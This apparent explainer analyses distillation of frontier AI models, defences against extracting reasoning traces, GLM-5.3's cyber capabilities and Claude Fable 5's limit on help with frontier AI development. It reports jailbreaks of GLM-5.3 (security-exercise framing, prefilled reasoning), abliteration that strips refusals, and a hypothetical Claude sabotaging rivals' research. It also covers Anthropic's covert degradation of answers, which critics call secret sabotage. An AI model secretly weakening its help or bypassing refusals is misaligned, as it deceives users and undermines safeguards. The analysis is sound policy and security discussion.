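Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight the campaigns, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At the prices Lambert gave in June, a trillion tokens on an Opus model would cost only $5 million to $25 million, depending on the mix of prompts and answers. Anthropic might never have collected some of that money, given the stolen cards.

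As a further defence, the US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, so that the data are less useful for training. A copier who doesn't notice may waste a whole training run. But an honest customer wouldn't notice either. A wrongly suspected researcher could publish results based on answers that the developer had deliberately made worse, whereas if she were visibly blocked, she would at least know that something was wrong.

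### OpenAI's tests in November

OpenAI published its own figures on 20 November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded on average 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. In a second test, the attackers tried to recover the reasoning for the current request. Their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

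OpenAI trained the new models to refuse such requests, added classifiers that check prompts and answers, and limited the reuse of hidden reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. It also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, and that the company is extending some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

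The test was fairly demanding, since the attackers adapted to the model's responses and OpenAI ran them on six different models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, more than a month after stopping the July campaign, yet a strong automated attacker could initially still get the earlier reasoning more than half the time.

### What the figures leave open

Even a low success rate can give a copier some data. If the rates in OpenAI's first test applied to single requests, the 16,000 requests of July would have produced about 8,640 traces under the old safeguards and 32 under the new ones. A million requests would still produce 2,000 traces under the new safeguards. Account bans would probably stop most copiers before they sent that many, but the test measures only the model's resistance, not how quickly accounts are banned.

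OpenAI's average also combines six attackers, whereas a real copier would use whichever method worked best. OpenAI compared an older model under old safeguards with a newer model under new ones, so the figures don't show which of the new layers helped, or whether the newer model was harder to trick for some other reason.

Anthropic measured real traffic, which is more realistic, but it can count only the extraction it detects. If a copier found a method that the classifiers miss, Anthropic's figure would look better even though the copying continued. Copiers may also have moved to another company's models, which would help Anthropic without reducing distillation overall. KultureGeek notes that no independent audit has confirmed the result, and Clubic reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

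The range from 90 to 99 per cent is also wide. At the lower end, a campaign the size of the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would still yield the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three February campaigns combined. At the upper end, it would yield 1.5 million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts tokens of reasoning rather than exchanges. The difference still matters because Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can provide significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

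If the improvements last, they are evidence against Lambert's guess that developers can't protect the reasoning without making their models much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI could test this directly by giving the same model difficult tasks with and without the protections. So far, the protections' known drawbacks are blocked requests, lost sales and extra work for programmers.

Neither company's headline figure covers the visible answers, which paying customers have to receive. Copiers can train on those answers without the hidden reasoning, though less efficiently. They also don't need their own accounts. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, probably to harvest its users' exchanges. In such cases the requests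 come from people with ordinary questions, so a classifier has no extraction attempts to detect. Anthropic would have to identify the service that keeps the records, and the service may already have sold them by then.

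## What a distilled model inherits: OpenAI's experiment and GLM-5.3

The safety argument against distillation is that the student acquires the teacher's dangerous skills but not its safeguards, and that someone then uses it to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says only that copying capabilities without the safety measures "may lead" to the use of powerful models without protection. The argument needs all three claims, because a student that learned only the teacher's tone would be harmless, and one that learned its skills would be about as dangerous as the original if its developer added good safeguards.

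### From style to ability

In 2023 there was good reason to doubt that much skill passed to the student. Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, and the models mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. Human raters thought they were competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

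Since then, copiers have begun to collect reasoning traces and records of tool use as well as finished answers. Developers also now commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which can reward the student only for correct answers, not for sounding confident.

A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cybersecurity skill of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

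### OpenAI's student models

OpenAI ran an experiment to test how much offensive skill a student model can learn from harmless work. A developer can block every request for an exploit and still answer thousands of questions about debugging and repairing software. Some of what a student model learns from those answers would also help an attacker.

OpenAI started every training run from the same pretrained student, a model that had learned from a large body of text but not yet from the teacher. The teacher supplied examples of coding and defensive cybersecurity work. One version of the student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The other learned from what a customer normally sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools. OpenAI compared the two on cybersecurity benchmarks after initial fine-tuning on this material and again after further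 reinforcement learning.

After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained only on summaries. After reinforcement learning, OKdiario reports, it did better only at the largest inference budget (the amount of computation a model may use to solve a task) that OpenAI tested. At smaller budgets, the student trained only on summaries did better.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning traces may limit the transfer of offensive skill. The result at the largest budget supports this, and that budget may matter most because a well-funded attacker can let a model work on a hard target for days. But at the smaller budgets, hiding the traces produced a better student, possibly because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish. If so, the traces would be more useful to a state intelligence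 service than to a criminal who wants to try thousands of targets cheaply.

Some accounts of the study leave out this reversal. Asianet Newsable mentions the lasting advantage at higher budgets but not the disadvantage at lower ones. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports only that the exact-trace students came out ahead after fine-tuning and "lightweight" reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning was light, the advantage might be larger or smaller for a copier who did much more of it.

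The experiment also compares distillation from visible answers with distillation from exact traces but has no baseline without distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the total benefit comes from the traces. Suppose, using invented scores, that the student would reach 30 points with reinforcement learning alone, 50 after learning from visible answers and 54 after learning from exact traces. Most of the benefit would then come from text that OpenAI has to show its customers, and hiding the traces would remove only a small part of it. If the student reached 49 points with reinforcement learning alone and the other two scores stayed the same, the visible answers would add little and the traces would provide most of the benefit.

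Hiding the traces also has a downside for honest users. O'Shei argues that people who run autonomous agents need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive. A summary may leave out the step that would have warned them.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In an independent study, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that OpenAI's experiment lacks. They trained small models on mathematics with distillation, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case. The combination beat both, so distillation added something that the models had not gained from reinforcement learning alone.

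The researchers explain this by looking at how often a model solves a problem within several attempts. Distillation raises the number of problems the student can solve at least occasionally, while reinforcement learning makes it solve them more reliably. CNAS argues similarly that copying is so useful because a model that can already solve more of the practice problems learns from harder examples.

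The arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the student makes 16 attempts at each practice problem. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

When all 16 attempts fail, the training has no correct answer to reinforce. If distillation raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 20, the chance of at least one success becomes

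1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56 per cent.

The student still fails this problem 19 times out of 20, so a test right after distillation would show little progress. But reinforcement learning can now train on the student's occasional successes.

This is a problem for developers who judge a defence by testing the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's outputs to make them worse for training. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. The altered outputs harmed the students at first, but after reinforcement learning, those from the two milder settings nearly matched a student that had learned from unaltered text and did better than one with no distillation. The strongest setting did lasting damage, but mainly because it made the teacher very bad. The researchers think even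 a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

They also examined summaries, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show in place of the full reasoning. They found that a copier can use summaries and final answers to produce approximate traces, and that after reinforcement learning these improve a student about as much as real traces do. The approximate traces don't have to match what the teacher wrote, as long as the student can learn a workable route to the answer from them. The three companies approved publication of these results.

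The student that OpenAI trained on summaries had no reconstructed traces to learn from, so the experiment may underestimate what a copier can get from visible text. But Javaheri and colleagues used distillation followed by reinforcement learning only on students with up to 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Most mathematics problems also take far fewer steps than an attack on a browser. Exact traces may remain valuable for long tasks, which would fit OpenAI's result at the largest budget. Repeating OpenAI's experiment with reconstructed traces would help settle this.

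### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu said it would delay the public release of the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from American models to build GLM-5.3. If that is right, the model is a real-world example of what the safety argument predicts.

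eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the scores that Z.ai published. Anthropic ran its own tests, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (overall score) | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
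| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Binary exploitation (taking control of a program) | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |

GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 12 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, whereas Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark. Z.ai's overall score probably includes credit for partial progress, since ExploitBench tracks the milestones a model reaches on the way to an exploit. Both results are consistent with GLM-5.3 being close to Mythos Preview and clearly behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. The difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance.

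Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the binary exploitation test. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released only two months before GLM-5.3, also failed every task.

Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits if customers regard a free competitor as dangerous, so outside confirmation matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and put it about four months behind the US frontier. Some of the American models in the comparison are available only to vetted users.

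### Where its skill came from

The new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that turns a general text model into a useful assistant or agent. It adds that cyber skill grew faster than Z.ai expected as the company scaled up this stage. The unchanged base model can't explain the gains, but distillation still could, because a developer copying another model would normally use that model's outputs during post-training.

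The timing fits Anthropic's accusation. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Anthropic places Zhipu's campaign in June and July, so Zhipu could have used the data to train GLM-5.3. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported in June that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, which is weak evidence either way.

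Zhipu also appears to have done much of the work itself. SemiAnalysis describes the company's own reinforcement learning system and its method for training on long tasks, and reports the company's claim that it more than doubled the speed of this training for GLM-5.3. Exploit development suits reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit works.

GLM-5.3's skill at exploits is also hard to explain by imitation alone. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it blocks exploit development by default on Opus, the model it says Zhipu collected reasoning from. Zhipu would therefore have struggled to collect many examples of a Claude model writing advanced exploits. It could still have copied general reasoning and programming skills, then used reinforcement learning to turn them into skill at exploitation. OpenAI's experiment followed a similar course,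 with harmless training data and cyber benchmarks, although it can't show how much the data contributed.

The amount of copying does not predict the result well. Anthropic attributes nearly seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to Zhipu, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed every task in the binary exploitation test. CAISI found that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, so it was not a weak model. Part of Moonshot's campaign may have come too late to influence K3, and the two companies may have wanted different skills. Still, if copied data were the main factor, one would expect Moonshot, which had far more of it, to have done better on the test.

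Distillation probably helped Zhipu, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it accounts for a tenth of GLM-5.3's cyber skill or most of it. Zhipu could find out by training the same base model again without the American data. Outsiders will have to infer the answer from its future models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. AISI put the gap at four to seven months. If distillation keeps Zhipu this close, the gap should widen now that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their reasoning harder to extract. If the gap stays the same, either Zhipu didn't depend on the copied reasoning or the new defences don't work as well as the companies believe. Changes in Zhipu's supply of computing power could also affect the gap, making the cause harder to identify.

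### Whether refusals carry over

A student model can inherit some of its teacher's safeguards, although developers often say it acquires only the skills. Safety classifiers, identity checks and monitoring are separate from the model, so the student can't learn them from the teacher's text, and a copier who wants them has to build them. Refusals are part of the model's answers. If the training data include a teacher declining to write ransomware, the student can learn to decline as well. Gudibande and colleagues saw this in 2023, when their imitation models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution along with its style. A copier who doesn't want the refusals can delete them from the data before training.

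Traits can also pass to a student less visibly. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. But the preference transferred only when teacher and student started from the same base model, or a very similar one. Zhipu trains its own base models, so GLM-5.3 is unlikely to have acquired Claude's caution in this way.

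Z.ai says it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the unmodified model refused a direct malicious request, and Tom's Hardware reports that it refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. It's unclear whether GLM-5.3 learned any of this behavior from Claude's answers, and the safety training Z.ai describes would be enough to explain it.

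Anthropic's researchers could often get past GLM-5.3's refusals. The model complied 64 per cent of the time when they presented the malicious task as an authorised security exercise, and 92 per cent of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. These attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place, but the comparison favours Claude because Anthropic controls the software around the model and can add further defences there.

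Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can also alter the model itself. Anthropic did this with abliteration, which changes a model's parameters to weaken its tendency to refuse. On two of three benchmarks, refusals fell from above 90 per cent to about 3 per cent and 2 per cent, while the model kept most of its scientific ability. The altered version cooperated in every run of the simulated attack. Other developers published their own modified versions within days of the launch.

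This weakness comes from the open weights, and an open-weight model trained without distillation would have it too. As CAISI noted of GLM-5.2, users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. Z.ai's screening and monitoring can protect its own service, but they don't come with the downloaded weights. If Zhipu had kept the model closed, it could have distilled from Claude and still maintained strong protections. The second claim in the safety argument therefore depends largely on what the copier does with the model.

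Zhipu seems to have taken the risk more seriously than before. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. The delay gave Zhipu time to improve the refusals, but a longer delay would not have made them hard to remove.

### What an attacker gains

Fasano and colleagues judge from tests that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. In one test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash received public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and combined them into a working exploit for a different type of processor. The model ran for eight hours, which cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, and needed 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. In another, the full model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and linked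 them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious page. A researcher spent less than an hour guiding the model over the course of a day.

These results show that someone who knows what to ask for can now produce exploits cheaply. They are weaker evidence about beginners, because Anthropic's researchers could recognise a promising lead and knew when the model had gone wrong. Attackers also need somewhere to run the model. Tom's Hardware points out that running a modified GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, which keeps out many amateurs but not a state or a successful criminal group. The Flash version presumably needs much less.

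Defenders also benefit from the same model. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the maintainer, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Small firms and independent researchers who struggle to get vetted access can use an open model, and it won't refuse to help them in the middle of an attack, whereas Anthropic's models refused when Hugging Face needed help in July.

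Distillation is responsible for only part of the harm that GLM-5.3 causes, because Zhipu would have built some model without it. How large a part depends on how much weaker or later that model would have been. If distillation saved Zhipu three months, attackers got these skills three months earlier, and defenders had three months less to find and repair flaws. That would be a serious loss, given that GLM-5.3 arrived only about four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. A ban on distillation would have done little to protect anyone from GLM-5.3 if distillation saved only two weeks.

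## Claude Fable 5's limits on help with frontier model development

A company that wants to catch up with Anthropic can train on Claude's answers, but its engineers can also use Claude to write training software, find bugs and plan experiments. Fable 5 limits its help with this work, and Anthropic at first designed the limit so that users would not notice it.

### The hidden safeguard

The rule was in a paragraph on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted it within a day of the release. Anthropic said that it would make Claude less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. It gave three examples:

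- pretraining pipelines, which prepare huge amounts of text and feed them to a model during the main stage of its training
- distributed training infrastructure, the software that divides training among many chips
- the design of accelerators, which are chips built for machine learning.

Under the limits on frontier model development, Fable 5 would still answer, but the answer would be worse and the user would get no notice. Flagged cybersecurity requests, by contrast, visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8.

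Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. Steering vectors change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, and v is a direction that tends to produce vague answers, the developer replaces h with

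h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the effect. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the rest of the model alone. One common form adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 between them. A developer can easily switch on such a small addition for flagged requests only.

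Weakening a model in a controlled way was difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made Mythos 5's reasoning fail repeatedly and led to what it calls apparent distress in the model. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress. In describing that version, Anthropic did not specify whether it would give vague answers or wrong ones. A subtly wrong answer would do a researcher more harm than a vague one, because it can ruin an experiment rather than just waste a few hours.

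Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. It could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent an average amount of traffic and all the affected requests came from them, the safeguard would weaken at least 30 per cent of the answers they received. They probably use Claude more than average, which would make the share lower. But even if the estimate is right, an AI research group could encounter the safeguard every day.

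### Anthropic's reasons

The card refers to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which the company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It listed several ways this could happen. Others could distil its models, learn from leaks or from studying the models, or benefit from the investment and computing capacity that its commercial success attracts. The list does not include customers who use Claude as an engineer. The June card extended the concern to them because recent models had become good enough to speed up AI development.

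In February Anthropic also conceded that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development makes the world more or less safe. Speed leaves less time to study capable models before they become dangerous, to improve safeguards, and to pass laws. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic added that it might be safer to reach advanced AI with today's training methods and before computing hardware becomes much more plentiful.

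These doubts matter less for the rule than they seem to, because the rule slows other developers but not Anthropic. Its value depends mainly on whether those developers are less careful than Anthropic.

Anthropic sees a second safety benefit in the safeguard, which gives other AI companies less reason to use Fable 5 for important research. If Claude had harmful goals that nobody had detected, it could sabotage that research, and Anthropic has much less ability to monitor Claude at other companies. Anthropic considers such goals unlikely, so this is at most a supporting reason for the safeguard.

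Anthropic gave a third reason after the rule became controversial. A spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help adversaries catch up, for instance by optimising their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The categories in the card cover a start-up in Texas as well as a Chinese chip designer, but this reason applies only to the chip designer.

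### The objection to secrecy

Some of Anthropic's usual allies, as well as its critics, objected immediately. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" lent support to people who consider AI safety an excuse for monopoly.

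Much of the anger was about the secrecy. As with the altered answers that US agencies recommend for suspected copiers, an honest researcher wouldn't know that anything was wrong. Critics also worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. If Fable 5 did badly on a test of machine learning skills, nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the model was weak or the safeguard had triggered. Users would also doubt answers that the safeguard never touched, because they couldn't tell which ones those were.

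Anthropic gave a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who gets a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, and each attempt reveals more about where the boundary is. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand much more testing, and building one takes time. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests, which meant an earlier release and very few false positives.

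The argument is sound but incomplete, because secrecy works worst against the users Anthropic was most worried about. A large AI company can give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same hundred tasks and compare the results. If Fable 5's lead over Opus is smaller on training software than on tasks the rule doesn't cover, the company has found the safeguard. A doctoral student with a small budget can't run that test. Anthropic had also announced the safeguard in a public document, so serious competitors knew what to look for.

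The company backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and revised the card on 11 June. On the website and apps, flagged requests now go to the latest Opus model and users see a notice. By default, software that uses the API gets a refusal with a reason, but its developer can choose to have an Opus model answer automatically instead.

Anthropic told Goldman that with the visible version, users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The revised card omits the earlier estimate of 0.03 per cent and says only that the rule should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9 per cent of attempts triggered a safeguard and finished on Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these, if any, involved the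 frontier development classifier.

### The objection to protecting a lead

Making the safeguard visible did not address the objection that Anthropic should not have the rule at all. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows science and harms humanity overall.

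Lambert had made both objections separately in his launch-day essay for Interconnects. He described the hidden safeguard as a tactic of "market entrenchment" and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier, as it did for other subjects. When Anthropic did so, he credited it for acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic has good reason not to want others to build frontier models with Fable, even if the reason is partly competitive. Few people would expect a company to lend its best engineer to a rival. Anthropic also points out that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to build competing models.

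But commercial and safety motives would lead to different rules. If Anthropic only wanted to avoid helping careless developers, it could exempt developers whose safeguards are as good as its own. The rule in the card has no such exemption. Anthropic's verification programmes relax only the safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a university group that trains language models can't use them to get Fable 5's full help. The rule fits the aim of protecting Anthropic's lead at least as well as it fits the stated safety concern. An exemption for developers who pass an outside safety audit would be good evidence that safety was the main motive.

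### Where frontier development begins

Limits on frontier model development are harder to define than a ban on ransomware, because the work is mostly ordinary programming, mathematics and data processing done on a very large scale. The table compares ten tasks. Anthropic has not published a ruling on each of them, so the last column is an inference from its three examples and its statement that most AI research is unaffected.

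| Task | Use in building a frontier model | Other uses | Likely result on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a very large pretraining run | Central | Few | Block |
| Dividing training among thousands of chips | Central | Large weather or protein models | Block |
| Designing an AI accelerator | Cheaper, faster training | Chips for cameras and hearing aids | Block |
| Writing a GPU kernel, a small program for the chips that train AI | Faster training | Games, physics, medical imaging | Unclear |
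| Removing duplicates from a huge text collection | Better training data | Search engines, archives | Unclear |
| Writing practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Stronger agents | Robotics, small research models | Unclear |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a firm's documents | Little | Customer service | Allow |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers | May suggest better designs | Finding hidden faults | Allow |
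| Testing whether a model will assist an attack | Shows developers what to improve | Safety checks, public oversight | Allow, unless another safeguard triggers |
| Teaching students to train a tiny language model | Almost none | Education | Allow, but with a risk of false positives |

Claude could write the same GPU kernel for a large company and a student, but how much it saves depends on the scale of the training run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one operation takes up 30 per cent of a run's time and the kernel performs it twice as fast. The whole run then takes 15 per cent less time. For a company that spends $100 million on the run, that is worth up to $15 million. For a student whose small model takes eight hours to train, it saves a little over an hour.

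Anthropic's card defines the restricted work by topic, which is the easiest approach for a classifier because the topic usually appears in the text. This approach can wrongly block a cancer researcher who is training a protein model on 200 chips. Anthropic doesn't mean to stop her, because she isn't building a language model, but her questions about dividing the work among the chips may look just like a rival's. The classifier may also let a rival's engineer get help with a program that finds near-identical documents in an enormous collection, because the request looks like work for a library.

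**Compute.** Legislators have preferred to count the operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, that go into training a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, not whom an AI model may help. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

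6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

A compute threshold would protect students and most university groups, but it would wrongly block a safety institute that wants to make a very large open-weight model harder to misuse. SB 53 counts the original training and later changes, so the model stays over the threshold even if the institute adds almost nothing. The threshold would also let through some of the most valuable research. Developers often test a new training method on small models first, and the method may then go into the next frontier model. A test with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 80,000 times fewer than the European threshold.

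Claude would also need to know how large the project is, which a single question rarely shows. But when Claude works as a programming agent, it often has the configuration files, which may state whether the code will run on eight chips or eight thousand.

Anthropic could restrict only the few dozen companies that could afford to train a frontier model. This would wrongly block a safety researcher at one of them who wants help testing whether its next model deceives people. It would also let through an engineer who uses a personal account or a front company. Anthropic says Chinese developers already used thousands of disguised accounts to distil Claude, and getting engineering help takes far fewer accounts.

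A rule based on purpose, which would bar help with building a competing frontier model, would address Anthropic's concern most directly. But the model would have to rely largely on what users say about their plans, and users may exaggerate or lie. The rule would block a start-up founder who says he is building "the next frontier model" when he is fine-tuning a small open model to answer dentists' emails, while a rival who describes a training run as coursework would get help. It also would not catch honest requests with unexpected consequences, such as a physicist's request for help with a kernel that he later publishes and an AI company adopts.

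**Uplift.** The last approach is to measure how much Claude's help would speed up frontier development beyond what other tools offer. This matches the reason for the rule, but it would wrongly block the physicist if her kernel were a breakthrough. It would also let through thousands of small jobs, such as fixing tests and tidying scripts, that any good model could do but that together might save a frontier developer months.

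Uplift is also hard to measure, though Anthropic's tests give some idea of what users lose under the fallback. In one test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about 30 attempts each, Mythos 5 made the training 70 times faster on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8 and 51 times for the older Opus 4.7. On this task, a flagged user would get code that runs about half as fast, but could still train a model. Opus 4.8 could probably do better if prompted to keep going, since it usually stopped after one further round of improvements, and its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best.

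The task is a rough guide, because a frontier developer has already made many of the obvious improvements to its code, so it would gain less from any model. The gap may also be wider on harder work. On the Diamond part of FrontierCode, a set of programming tasks from real open-source projects, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7 per cent.

Combining these tests would work better than using any one alone. Anthropic could use the topic to choose which requests to examine more closely, allow those whose code shows a small project, and offer verification to universities and safety institutes with larger ones. This would still miss a determined rival with a good cover story. But it would spare most of the researchers who complained in June from the restrictions, and a rival that had to split its work into small, disguised pieces would save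 less time than it hoped.

### Later models and other companies

Anthropic has said little about the rule since June. The summary and introduction of the Fable 5.1 system card describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but do not mention frontier development. The same is true of the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model has the safeguards developed for Anthropic's most capable models, which may or may not include this rule.

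This silence is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the rule. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 listed the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, but left out the one for frontier development, which then appeared only in the card. The position is no clearer for Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

The question matters more with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic rates as equal to or slightly better than Mythos 5.1 at AI research. Under the June design, a flagged request goes to the most recent Opus model. If Opus 5.5 has no similar restriction, a rival whose request to Fable 5.1 is flagged would still get help that is about as good, and the restriction on Fable 5.1 would achieve almost nothing. If Opus 5.5 does have one, the restriction now covers a cheaper and more widely used model, and Anthropic should tell researchers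 so.

Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced an equivalent filter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both track whether their models can speed up AI research, but tracking that ability doesn't withhold it from customers. Both companies' contracts also limit the use of their models to build competing ones, but those terms don't make the models' answers worse for a student asking about distributed training.

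### Anthropic's own use of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude for the same kind of work it limits for others. Its staff used Mythos 5 extensively before the release, for example to investigate a new way of steering a model and to improve the robustness of a system for running evaluations. The company says AI speeds up its research meaningfully, mainly in engineering, but falls well short of doubling the overall pace of progress.

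Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, thinks these limits are backwards. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that if the company with the best model wants to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using that model for frontier research and give everyone else access. He says the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he objects that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its stated concern. That objection became more pointed in September, when Anthropic called for pacing the frontier.

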